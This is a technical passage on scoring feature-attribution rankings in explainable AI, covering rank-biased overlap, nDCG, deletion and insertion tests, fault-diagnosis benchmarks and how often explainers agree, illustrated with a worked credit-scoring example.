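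The earlier table lists the overlaps for the two explainers. From depth 8 on they equal 1 because both lists contain the same eight features. At $p = 0.9$ the weighted averages are 0.93 for A and 0.89 for B. At $p = 0.5$ they are 0.97 and 0.81. The gap is wider because a quarter of readers stop at the second line, where B's overlap is one half.

At $p = 0.9$, 65 per cent of readers stop within the first ten ranks, but those ranks carry about 86 per cent of the total weight, because a feature near the top is counted again in the overlap at every greater depth. The first feature alone carries 26 per cent. At $p = 0.5$, the first ten ranks carry over 99.9 per cent of the weight and the first feature carries 69 per cent.

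This makes it hard to test how much the attention assumption matters by varying $p$. Raising $p$ models a reader who goes further down the list, but RBO still gives the top places more weight. A scores higher than B at every value of $p$, and even on a plain average of the eight overlaps, by 0.86 to 0.82. An evaluator who tried several values of $p$ and found the same winner each time might conclude that the result did not depend on top-weighting, when every version was top-weighted.

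*A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides software for rank-biased alignment, a related measure that gives each feature a weight based on the average of its places in the two lists. A feature that is second in one list and seventh in the other gets the weight of place 4.5. On this measure, A scores higher than B at $p = 0.5$ (0.957 to 0.895), but B scores slightly higher at $p = 0.9$ (0.9971 to 0.9967). The two measures assume the same kind of reader and use the same parameter but behave differently, so $p$ alone doesn't determine how much a ranking error lowers the score.

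### Short lists, ties and related features

RBO's sum has infinitely many terms, but explanations are short. If an evaluator sees only the first four lines of A's list and of the reference ranking, A's score at $p = 0.9$ could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.98, depending on the lines that follow. Corsi and Urbano (2024) note in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that the usual solution is to report an extrapolated score, which assumes that the overlap stays the same after the last visible line. For A, the overlap there is 75 per cent and the extrapolated score is 0.82. The full lists give 0.93, so the extrapolation is too low here.

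Stopping the sum at the end of the list causes a different problem. Giles, Hosseini and colleagues (2022), in *Faking feature importance*, used RBO to check whether artificial data preserve the feature rankings of the real data, and wrote the formula with a sum that ends at depth $k$. Taken literally, this formula gives two identical lists of eight features a score of 0.57 at $p = 0.9$, because it leaves out the weights beyond the eighth depth. Some of their scores for a dataset with three features were very close to 1, so their software may well have corrected for this. A reported RBO of 0.57 could therefore mean either mediocre or perfect agreement.

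Ties can change the score too. Suppose an explainer ties missed payments and debt ratio for first place, and the reference ranks one of them first. At depth 1, the overlap is 1 or 0, depending on which one the software happens to put first. Webber and colleagues treat tied items as sharing a place, which makes the overlap 0.67. Corsi and Urbano recommend averaging over all possible orders when one list is a reference, which makes it 0.50.

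They also compared two ways of breaking ties, at random and by document ID. The choice changed RBO by more than the usual two-decimal precision in 10 per cent of comparisons between real search rankings and 66 per cent of those between synthetic ones. Breaking ties by ID inflated the scores because it put tied documents in the same order in both lists. Feature rankings could have the same problem if software leaves tied features in the order of the data columns, especially when an explainer gives many features a score of zero.

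All of these measures match features by name, so they treat two features as entirely different even if they carry nearly the same information. Debt ratio, for example, probably falls as income rises, since income is its denominator. Giles and colleagues proposed a version of RBO that gives partial credit for correlated features. If debt ratio and income had a correlation of −0.6 and no other features were correlated, B's overlap at depth 2 would rise from 0.50 to 0.80.

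Jones, Deligianni and colleagues (2023) dealt with the same problem in *Consensus of state of the art mortality prediction models* by grouping related features before ranking them. They compared six models trained on the health records of about 380,000 people in the Glasgow area. After grouping, the average RBO between the models' feature rankings rose from 0.36 to 0.66 for predicting death from any cause, and from 0.32 to 0.71 for sudden death. Some of the rise may come from having fewer items to rank. Still, a doctor might not consider it a disagreement if two models ranked two blood tests for the same condition in opposite orders.

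### How fast the discounts fall

The discount curves are fairly close together for eight features but diverge in longer lists. The next table shows the weight of the 30th and 60th places relative to the first, and the share of the total weight that falls below the tenth place in a list of 60. The last two columns show nDCG scores for the credit example, with each curve as the discount and inverted ranks as gains, so the sizes of the attributions don't affect the scores.

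| Discount | 30th place | 60th place | Weight below 10th | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$ | 0.20 | 0.17 | 69% | 0.973 | 0.970 |
| One over rank | 0.03 | 0.02 | 37% | 0.963 | 0.955 |
| Geometric, $p = 0.5$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.1% | 0.960 | 0.936 |
| Geometric, $p = 0.75$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6% | 0.933 | 0.934 |
| Geometric, $p = 0.9$ | 0.05 | 0.00 | 35% | 0.956 | 0.964 |
| Geometric, $p = 0.95$ | 0.23 | 0.05 | 58% | 0.975 | 0.981 |

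The logarithmic discount does not fit readers who stop early. It implies that a fifth of readers reach the 30th feature, and that 70 per cent of those who reach the tenth also reach the 30th. In a list of 60 features, more than two thirds of the discount's weight lies below the tenth place, although low gains there usually limit the effect on the score. A geometric discount with $p = 0.5$ or 0.75 gives those places almost no weight. At $p = 0.95$, however, it gives the 30th place slightly more weight than the logarithmic discount does, so a geometric discount falls steeply only if $p$ is low enough.

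Carterette shows that the one-over-rank discount describes a population of geometric readers in which every level of persistence is equally common. He also reports that studies of click logs found rank-biased precision, which uses the geometric discount, closer to real behaviour than DCG. DCG was still far more widely used, and he suspected that it might be measuring something else that developers find useful.

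Only the discount changes in the last two columns, so they show the effect of the attention assumption alone. A scores higher with an impatient reader ($p = 0.5$) and B with a patient one (0.9 or 0.95). They nearly tie at 0.75, which is roughly the average chance of reading on in the eye-tracking study of searchers described earlier. With points as gains, A scores higher in every row. An evaluator who cares about the size of errors can therefore choose A without knowing much about readers, but one who cares only about order needs to know how patient they are.

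The same kind of reversal occurs with real data. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 artistic styles by how much each had influenced pictures from an image generator. (These are attributions to groups of training data rather than to features, but the scoring is the same.) The reference ranking came from retraining the model without each style in turn. A simple method based on visual similarity had a lower Spearman correlation with the reference than an older attribution method, 0.117 against 0.147. But it found the most influential style for 34 per cent of pictures, compared with 5 per cent for the older method, and it also scored higher on nDCG@3 and RBO.

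Murata and colleagues preferred the top-weighted measures because they wanted to identify the main influences, for purposes such as copyright assessment and paying artists. This reason comes from the task and doesn't depend on where people look. It is well suited to finding the main source of a picture, but less suited to a scheme that pays every artist a share, because an error in tenth place then costs somebody money.

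## Checking a ranking against known causes or by removing features

The scores in the last section used a reference ranking taken from the credit model's formula. Most models have no formula that easy to read, so an evaluator has to get a reference ranking from another source or use a method that doesn't need one, which is to remove features in ranked order and see how the model's output changes.

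### Where a reference ranking comes from

The most reliable reference comes from a model simple enough to inspect. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) made one for images by setting a neural network's weights by hand instead of training it. The network detects small patterns and combines them with "and", "or" and "not" to choose a class, so they could trace each pixel's influence back from the output. On this network, two widely used gradient methods, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad, both had a precision of 0.70 for pixels that supported the class, but 0.44 and 0.47 respectively for pixels that counted against it.

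Even with a hand-built model, Brandt and colleagues had to decide what "correct" meant. A pixel can matter because it raised the score of the class, because a different pixel value would have raised that score, or because it affected a rival class. They counted only pixels that actually changed the true class's score, and they acknowledge that some explainers are designed to highlight something else. They also left out some images where the right answer was ambiguous. Their network is much simpler than the ones people use in practice, so an explainer could pass this test and still fail on a real model.

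Researchers can also train a model in the normal way on data they generate themselves. For example, they could generate loan applicants whose repayment depends only on missed payments and income, and treat those two features as the right answer. The model may still rely on other features. If debt ratio closely tracks income, the model could use debt ratio instead and predict almost as well. An explainer that correctly reported this would score lower than one that wrongly named income.

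Planting a feature avoids part of this problem. The evaluator adds a marker, such as a code on the application form, to the rejected cases in the training data, and then checks that adding or removing the marker changes the trained model's predictions. A good explainer should rank the marker near the top. But the evaluator still doesn't know the correct order of the other features. And if the marker's effect is strong enough for the evaluator to be sure the model uses it, the marker is probably easier for an explainer to find than most real influences.

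For text and images, people often provide the reference by marking the words that justify a label or outlining the object in a photograph. Relevance Rank Accuracy, one measure that Brandt and colleagues describe, is the share of the top $K$ pixels that fall inside the outline, where $K$ is the total number of pixels inside it. This is top-k overlap with a cutoff that depends on the object's size.

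But people mark what would convince them, which may not be what the model used. Brandt and colleagues point out that an animal classifier may rely more on the face than the tail, while an outline of the animal gives both equal weight. A classifier may also rely on the background, like the one that told wolves from huskies by the snow. An accurate explainer would highlight the snow and score close to zero against an outline of the animal.

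(Some evaluators use another explainer's ranking as the reference, which tests agreement and not accuracy.)

### Finding the cause of a fault

In machine monitoring, engineers sometimes know what caused a fault, often because they introduced it deliberately, so a ranking can be checked against the known cause. An anomaly detector monitors dozens of sensors and raises an alarm when the readings look abnormal. In anomaly diagnosis, it also ranks the sensors, usually by how far each one's reading is from the value the detector predicted. Evaluators then compare this ranking with the labelled causes.

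They commonly use two measures. If a fault has $G$ true causes,

$$\text{HitRate@}P\% = \frac{\text{number of true causes in the first } k \text{ places}}{G}, \qquad k = \frac{P}{100}\,G.$$

NDCG@P% is nDCG with the same cutoff, usually with a gain of 1 for each labelled cause and 0 for everything else. *Causal Disentanglement Learning for Accurate Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) explains that if there are 10 true causes, $P = 150$ means looking at the first 15 sensors.

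*MOON* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five sensors. The true causes are sensors 2 and 3, and the detector ranks the sensors 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. HitRate@100% covers the first two places and finds one of the two causes, so it is 0.50. HitRate@150% covers the first three places and finds both, so it is 1. With the common logarithmic discount, NDCG@100% is 0.61 and NDCG@150% is 0.92. NDCG@150% is below 1 because sensor 1, which is not a cause, ranks above sensor 3.

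Because the cutoff depends on the number of causes, a perfect list always scores 1. A fixed cutoff of five places would be too long for a fault with two causes and too short for one with ten. But an engineer reading the list doesn't know how many causes there are, so they couldn't use this cutoff to decide when to stop reading. Small faults also create a rounding problem, since 150 per cent of one cause is one and a half places.

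Kim and colleagues proposed a new detector called CDRL4AD, and Yao and colleagues proposed one called MOON, which uses SHAP values to rank the sensors. Both teams compared their detector with older ones. They evaluated diagnosis only on the Server Machine Dataset because their other datasets don't label the causes. This dataset has 38 measurements from each of 28 servers. The table shows some of their results.

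| Detector | Evaluated by | HitRate@100% | HitRate@150% | NDCG@100% | NDCG@150% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDRL4AD | Kim and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| USAD | Kim and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| GDN | Kim and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| MAD-GAN | Kim and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| TranAD | Kim and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
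| MOON | Yao and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| TranAD | Yao and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| MAD-GAN | Yao and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

The position discount reverses the order of two detectors here. At the 100 per cent cutoff, MAD-GAN finds more of the causes than GDN (0.62 against 0.56), but GDN has the higher NDCG (0.67 against 0.60) because it places the causes it finds nearer the top. Which is better for an engineer depends on whether they read to the cutoff or only the first few lines.

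The new detectors, CDRL4AD and MOON, each beat the next-best detector by only about 0.01 on NDCG@100%. Scores for the same detector differ by more than that between evaluations. TranAD scores 0.08 lower in Yao and colleagues' evaluation than in Kim and colleagues', and MAD-GAN scores 0.18 lower. The two teams used different servers from the dataset and may have trained the detectors differently.

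The server dataset may also be fairly easy. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a detector's top three sensors included at least one true cause. On the server data, a trivial method scored highest, at 96 per cent. It predicted zero for every sensor and ranked the sensors by how unusual their readings were compared with the recent past. The best detector overall, which used a separate small neural network for each sensor, scored 95 per cent on the server data but only 63 and 54 per cent on two datasets from water systems.

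Garg and colleagues' measure suits an engineer who only needs a starting point. In one case from Yao and colleagues, three disk measurements were abnormal, and MOON ranked two of them in its top three. HitRate@100% is 0.67, but an engineer who saw either one would have had enough reason to check the disk.

Scores are lower on the water systems because a fault can disturb other sensors, which a detector may then rank as causes. Suppose a valve fails and the water level in a tank drops. A list with the tank level at the top may accurately explain why the detector raised the alarm but still be wrong about what broke. Garg and colleagues explicitly define "causes" as the sensors that made the algorithm flag an anomaly, not the root causes. Checking any ranking against root-cause labels therefore tests the detector and its explanation together, and a low score doesn't show which one was at fault.

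### When strong detectors rank no better than chance

Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) published a harder benchmark in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*. They ran a cluster of storage servers for 18 hours at a time and recorded 171 measurements every minute. In most runs they caused a fault by cutting off disks, disrupting a server's network connection or killing storage software. This produced 215 recordings, 83 of them normal, with labels for the measurements belonging to the targeted components.

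One study tested 18 detectors and selected three of the strongest, which worked in different ways. For each, it ranked the measurements by their contribution to the anomaly score and calculated the ranking's nDCG. The rankings were almost indistinguishable from random order. A detector could therefore detect faults well and still give almost no indication of where they were.

In contrast, Garg and colleagues found that the detector best at detection was also best at diagnosis. The difference may come partly from how success was defined, since Garg and colleagues required only one correct sensor in the top three. Stanzione and colleagues also labelled only measurements tied to the targeted components, so a measurement elsewhere that changed because of the fault counts as an error.

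The detectors did worst on disk failures, which affected 4 measurements on average when one disk failed and 12 when several did. They did best on simultaneous failures of storage software, which affected about 140 of the 171 measurements. But scoring well by luck is also much easier when a fault affects many measurements. The table gives the average score of a random order, using yes/no gains and the common discount.

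| Measurements affected, out of 171 | HitRate@100% | HitRate@150% | nDCG for the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 140 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With 140 true causes, the 150 per cent cutoff is 210 places, more than the list contains, so every possible order gets a perfect HitRate. An nDCG of 0.90 would be excellent for a failed disk but worse than chance for the widest faults. Readers therefore need a random baseline to interpret these scores. Stanzione and colleagues included one, but the two 2025 comparisons don't report one for diagnosis.

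The assumption that users read the top features also matters less for a fault this wide. No engineer needs to read 140 names, and with yes/no labels any ten of them would make a perfect top ten. Telling the engineer in one sentence that the storage software had failed on a particular server would probably be more useful than any ranking.

### The deletion test

Yao and colleagues use a different kind of check in MOON to decide how many of the ranked sensors to report. With eight sensors, MOON replaces the readings of the top four with normal ones and checks whether the detector still finds an anomaly. If the anomaly is gone, the top four include all the sensors needed to explain it, and MOON tries the top two. If it remains, MOON moves further down the list. The check uses the detector's output instead of labels.

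The deletion test applies the same idea to a whole ranking. It replaces the top feature with a neutral value, records the model's output, then replaces the second feature as well, and so on to the end of the list. If the ranking is good, the output should change quickly. The insertion test starts with every feature neutral and restores the real values in ranked order. Evaluators usually plot the output against the number of features replaced or restored, and summarize each curve by its average height, or equivalently the area under it.

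In the credit example, removing a feature means setting it to the average applicant's value, which restores the points that the feature took off. The table shows the total points regained after each removal.

| Features removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 | 65 | 77 | 85 | 91 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 81.4 |
| A | 40 | 65 | 77 | 79 | 82 | 86 | 92 | 100 | 77.6 |
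| B | 40 | 52 | 60 | 66 | 70 | 73 | 98 | 100 | 69.9 |

The best possible score here is 81.4, and a random order averages 56.3. A's score is 85 per cent of the way from the random average to the best, and B's is 54 per cent of the way. B loses most of its points between the second and sixth removals, before debt ratio has been removed.

### The discount hidden in the test

The deletion test doesn't mention readers, but it does weight positions. Let $c_r$ be the contribution of the feature in place $r$ of a list of $n$ features. In an additive model, the total change after $k$ removals is the sum of the first $k$ contributions. The feature in place $r$ is part of that sum at steps $r, r+1, \dots, n$, which is $n-r+1$ of the $n$ steps. The average over all the steps is therefore

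$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{k} c_r \;=\; \sum_{r=1}^{n} c_r \times \frac{n-r+1}{n}.$$

This has the same form as discounted cumulative gain, with the contributions as gains and weights that fall linearly with rank. With eight features, the weights are 1, 7/8, 6/8 and so on down to 1/8. Debt ratio adds 21.9 points to the average when it is ranked second, but only 6.3 when it is ranked seventh.

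The discount exists because a feature removed early stays out for the rest of the test, not because of any assumption about attention. If it did describe readers, they would be equally likely to stop after any line, and would read four and a half lines of the credit list on average.

The implied reader also reads further down a longer list. A feature in seventh place has a weight of 0.25 in a list of 8 and 0.90 in a list of 60. If each pixel in a 224 by 224 image is a feature, the 5,000th pixel still has 90 per cent of the weight of the first. A deletion score for an image is therefore only slightly top-weighted, and is a weak test of whether the first few hundred pixels are in the right order.

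Some versions of the test use only a few cutoffs. In work on text models, comprehensiveness is the change in output after removing the top $k$ features, so a larger number is better. Sufficiency is the change after keeping only the top $k$, so a smaller number is better. For the credit example with $k = 3$, comprehensiveness is 77 for A and 60 for B, and sufficiency is 23 for A and 40 for B. The two measures always add up to 100 here because the model is additive, so the second adds no information.

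Comprehensiveness at a single cutoff $k$ gives the first $k$ places full weight and the rest none. Averaging it over several cutoffs makes the weight fall in steps. With cutoffs of 1, 2 and 4, first place has a weight of 1, second place two thirds, third and fourth place one third each, and the rest zero. Averaging over every cutoff makes the weight fall linearly with rank, as in the deletion test.

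An evaluator could fit the deletion test to a reader by weighting its steps. Giving half the weight to the first step, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on would produce almost the same geometric discount as for a reader with a persistence of 0.5. The usual deletion test counts every step equally, which also sets a discount, though the evaluator may not have considered it.

The derivation also holds when contributions have different signs, but the standard order, by absolute value, then no longer gives the highest average. If income had *raised* the applicant's score by 30 points, it would be the second most influential feature. Removing it second would lower the score, undoing most of the gain from removing missed payments, and the average would be only 43.0. Moving income to last place would raise the average to 71.5. A deletion test that counts changes in the output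 in only one direction therefore penalizes lists sorted by absolute value.

### Interactions

The derivation assumes that each feature contributes the same amount regardless of the other features. Suppose the earlier model, which subtracts 30 points only if an applicant has both missed payments and heavy debt, also subtracts 12 points for low income. The neutral applicant has no missed payments, no heavy debt and an average income. SHAP attributes 15 points each to missed payments and debt, and 12 to income. These are the average changes for three removal orders:

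| Order | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, debt, income | 34 | 24 |
| Missed payments, income, debt | 38 | 18 |
| Income, missed payments, debt | 32 | 22 |

The order based on SHAP values does best on insertion, but on deletion it does worse than the order that puts income between the other two features. Removing missed payments restores the full 30 points, so removing debt next has no effect and income is a better second choice. In insertion, missed payments have no effect until debt is added, so placing the two together works better. When the SHAP values are used as contributions, the linear formula gives 29 for the SHAP order, which matches the result of neither test.

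If either problem alone were instead enough to lose the 30 points, removing only missed payments would change nothing, because heavy debt would still trigger the penalty. A deletion test could make both features look unimportant until it removed the second one.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) describes the condition that a ranking needs, called monotonicity, which requires that the best set of $n$ features always be part of the best set of $n+1$. The model with the interaction doesn't meet this condition. The best single feature to insert is income, which accounts for 12 points, but the best pair is missed payments and debt, which together account for 30. No single ranking can put income first and also have the other two features as its top two.

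Additive models always meet the condition, but Møller and colleagues call it "arguably unrealistic" for many real models. They argue that anyone who presents a single ranking implicitly assumes the condition holds, since otherwise each length of list would need its own explanation. This problem affects rankings in general, including those scored with nDCG and RBO. The deletion test only makes it easier to see, because it runs the model on each shortened set.

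Møller and colleagues also treat insertion and deletion as two views of the same curve when both use the same replacement values. This holds for the deletion formula they print, which removes the *lowest*-ranked features first, but not for the usual test, which removes the highest-ranked first, as the table shows.

### What to put in a feature's place

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the test has to replace it with some value. The choice of value affects the score even in an additive model. The credit model takes off 20 points per missed payment, and the applicant has missed three. Replacing three with the average, which is one, adds back 40 points, while replacing it with zero adds back 60. The replacement therefore affects the gains that the linear discount applies to.

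Removing a feature can also create inputs that don't make sense. If the test raises an applicant's income to the average but leaves the debt ratio alone, it unintentionally implies that the applicant has larger debts too. A model may also respond unpredictably to inputs unlike any in its training data, so blacking out part of a photograph may change the output even if the hidden part was unimportant.

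Møller and colleagues measured how much the replacement matters for ConvNeXt, an image classifier. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, both based on the probability of the original class. A good ranking makes that probability rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion, so a larger difference is better.

| Explainer | Random noise | Black pixels | Blur |
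|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

The three explainers stay in the same order when the replacement changes, but the gaps between them differ. Ra-NEM, the paper's own method, leads RISE by 0.20 with black pixels and by only 0.06 with blur. If two explainers had closer scores, their order could easily change with the replacement.

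Remove-and-retrain, known as ROAR, avoids testing a model on unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on data with the top features already removed, so that the training and test inputs are of the same kind. But the result describes the new model, which may use other features to make up for the missing ones. If debt ratio is removed, a retrained credit model can recover part of the information from income, and its accuracy may barely fall even if the original model relied heavily on debt ratio. ROAR is therefore better at showing which information the remaining features can't replace than at showing what a particular model used. It also takes a lot of computation, since it requires training a new model for each explainer at every cutoff.

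### Training an explainer to pass

If deletion and insertion curves are the standard of quality, an explainer can be trained to produce rankings that score well on them. Møller and colleagues built a second neural network, Ra-NEM, to do this. It takes an image classifier's internal signals and gives each pixel a score. During training, it draws a random number $k$, keeps the top $k$ pixels, replaces the rest with black, blur or noise, and runs the classifier. The training rewards scores that keep the classifier's original answer probable. Picking the top $k$ is an all-or-nothing step that ordinary training can't adjust gradually, so Ra-NEM adds random noise to the scores and uses a smooth approximation of the selection.

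Every value of $k$ is equally likely, so Ra-NEM trains on the average over all cutoffs. In an additive model, this averaging would give exactly the linear discount derived above.

The method did well by its own standard, the insertion score minus the deletion score. Møller and colleagues tested it on 1,000 photographs with four classifiers, and it averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It ranked first on three of the classifiers and fifth on VGG16, an older one, where it scored 0.139 lower than RISE. It took about 0.004 seconds per image, while RISE took almost 13 seconds.

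An explainer that trains on a test should do well on it, so these scores alone are weak evidence that Ra-NEM gives better explanations. Two of the rival methods are also at a disadvantage on these curves because they pick out a set of important pixels without trying to rank them. Møller and colleagues therefore ran other checks. One was still a removal test, though a different one. On ConvNeXt, they had to black out 21 per cent of the pixels in Ra-NEM's order before the classifier changed its answer, compared with 44 per cent for RISE. Ra-NEM's explanations also changed least when the researchers added slight noise to the images, and changed almost completely when they scrambled the classifier's weights, as they should if the explanations depend on the classifier.

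Ra-NEM's scores are meaningful only as a ranking. A pixel with twice the score of another doesn't have twice the effect, so an evaluator shouldn't use the scores as gains in nDCG. Because $k$ is chosen uniformly, training also rarely focuses on the top of the list. For a 224-by-224 image, only about 1 per cent of the cutoffs drawn would be 500 pixels or fewer. An explainer meant for people who look only at the few most important parts of an image would need to be trained on small cutoffs much more often.

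## Whether explainers agree on the top features, and whether the top stays put

An evaluator without a reference ranking can still compare explanations of the same prediction, either from two explainers or from two runs of one explainer. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is right, but if the top three features change with the explainer or the random seed, someone who reads only those three is learning partly about the explanation software.

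### How often explainers agree

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works on any model), and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They used four datasets, which were COMPAS (seven features of criminal defendants), German Credit (twenty features of loan applicants), sentences from news articles, and photographs.

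For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly throughout, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either in the second. This is probably partly because the first pair measures how sensitive the model is to each feature, while the second also takes the feature's value into account.

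Agreement was worse on the news sentences. With $k$ set to 11, about a quarter of the words in an average sentence, rank agreement (the share of positions where both lists have the same word) was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large patches of each image, had a top-$k$ overlap of 0.95. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

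These numbers should be compared with chance. Two random orders of $n$ features have an average overlap of $k/n$ in their first $k$ places and an average rank agreement of $1/n$. For COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features, so random lists would overlap by 0.71 on average, and no two lists could overlap by less than 0.60. An overlap of 0.75 would therefore be weak evidence of agreement on COMPAS but strong evidence on the news sentences.

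Rank agreement on COMPAS fell as $k$ grew, which means the explainers agreed on features' exact ranks more often near the top of the list than further down.

### When agreement is lower at the top

*Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues, 2020) seems to point the other way. It compared two explainers, TreeInterpreter and SHAP's TreeExplainer, on a random forest trained to predict how long database queries would take. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each tree and credits each change in the prediction to the feature tested at that point, so it considers only one order of features, while SHAP averages over all orders.

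The median RBO between the two rankings was 0.77 for all features, 0.65 for the top five and 0.61 for the top three. For a user who reads only the top three features, 0.61 is the relevant figure, and 0.77 overstates the agreement.

The lower score for the top three doesn't necessarily mean that the explainers disagree more about those features. Two full lists contain the same features, so their overlap always reaches 1 at the bottom, which raises the overall score. If RBO is a plain average of the overlaps at each depth, two random orders of ten features score on average 0.55 over the whole list and 0.20 over the top three. The scores of 0.77 and 0.61 are each about halfway between the corresponding random score and perfect agreement.

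For the same pair of lists, one metric can fall while another rises as more of the top features are compared. In the credit example, the rank agreement between explainer B's list and the reference ranking falls from 0.33 for the top three features to 0.14 for the top seven. Their average overlap rises from 0.72 to 0.79 over the same range because debt ratio appears later in B's list.

Sharma and colleagues concluded from the median of 0.61 that the explainers shared only one of their top three features for more than half of the queries. With a plain average, two lists that have the same first feature and nothing else in common score 0.61, since $(1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.61$. But two lists with the same three features in reverse order score only 0.50, so some queries below the median could have had all three features in common.

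The disagreement mattered when the researchers changed one system setting and checked which feature's attribution changed most. The changed setting ranked first in 82 per cent of cases with TreeInterpreter and 61 per cent with SHAP. It ranked in the top three in 97 and 86 per cent of cases, so the choice of explainer mattered more to someone who looked only at the top feature.

### Agreement with a logical definition of importance

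*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) compares LIME and SHAP with an attribution based on logic. The method looks for minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature's formal attribution is the share of these minimal sets that contain it.

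This definition can give a very different order from SHAP even on a simple model. Suppose the lender rejects anyone at least 76 points below average, and each feature can take either the applicant's value or the average value. Missed payments and debt ratio account for 65 points, and no set can reach 76 without both. The other 11 points can come from income alone or from six combinations of the smaller features, such as years employed and loan size, so there are seven minimal sets.

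| Feature | Points lost | Minimal sets containing it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Debt ratio | 25 | 7 of 7 |
| Income | 12 | 1 of 7 |
| Years employed | 8 | 3 of 7 |
| Loan size | 6 | 4 of 7 |
| Account age | 4 | 3 of 7 |
| Recent enquiries | 3 | 3 of 7 |
| Postcode | 2 | 2 of 7 |

Income drops from third place to last because it can supply the missing 11 points by itself, so it never has to be combined with the smaller features. Yu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to shorter sets, which made almost no difference in their experiments and wouldn't move income out of last place here.

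On 11 tabular datasets, the average Kendall correlation with the formal ranking ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP. RBO ranged from 0.39 to 0.68 for LIME and from 0.44 to 0.67 for SHAP. The table shows four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Kendall, LIME | Kendall, SHAP | RBO, LIME | RBO, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 9 | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
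| Australian | 14 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Pima | 8 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The lending data have the worst Kendall correlations of all 11 datasets, but their RBO is higher than that of the Australian data, which have the best. One explanation is that the explainers agree on the first few features of the lending data and disagree about the rest. Another is that the lending list is simply shorter. Two random orders of $n$ features have an average RBO of

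$$\frac{1-p^n}{n(1-p)},$$

which at $p = 0.9$ is 0.68 for 9 features and 0.55 for 14. Yu and colleagues report no value of $p$ with their scores, so it's hard to tell whether an RBO of 0.6 is better than chance. Explainers A and B in the credit example show how far apart the two measures can be. Compared directly with each other, they have a Kendall correlation of −0.07 and an RBO of 0.82 at $p = 0.9$, where random orders average 0.71.

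Yu and colleagues call LIME's and SHAP's attributions "quite erroneous", but they acknowledge that this follows only if the formal definition is the right one. SHAP would be more useful to someone who wants to know how many points the applicant lost because of income.

### Why the top moves

LIME and most general-purpose versions of SHAP can also rank features differently from one run to the next, because they draw different samples with each new random seed. Features with close scores are the most likely to swap ranks.

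Suppose sampling adds an independent random error to each attribution in the credit example, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Missed payments and debt ratio are 15 points apart and would swap about once in 5,000 runs. Income and years employed are 4 points apart and would swap in 17 per cent of runs, changing which features are in the top three. Recent enquiries and postcode are one point apart and would swap in 41 per cent. The top of this list is stable because its gaps are large. If the first two features were one point apart, they would swap as often as the last two.

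A small change to the input can reorder the list even if the explainer uses no random sampling. A gradient ranking never changes in a linear model, because the derivatives are the same for every applicant, but in a neural network the derivatives can change quickly as the input changes. Suppose the derivative for one feature is 0.3 larger than the derivative for another, and the difference shrinks by 0.1 for every extra thousand dollars of income. An applicant who earns $4,000 more would see the two features in the opposite order, even if the prediction barely changed.

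The usual numerical distance between two sets of attributions can miss changes in the top features, in tabular data as well as in images. Chen and colleagues altered a tabular input in two ways. The first alteration gave an explanation at a distance of 2.4 from the original, with the same top three features. The second gave a closer explanation, at 1.1, that kept only two of the three.

In the credit example, raising the attribution for missed payments from 40 to 60 points gives a distance of 20 and leaves the order unchanged. Lowering income from 12 to 9.5 and raising years employed from 8 to 10.5 gives a distance of only 3.5, but replaces a feature in the top three.

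### Ranking thickness

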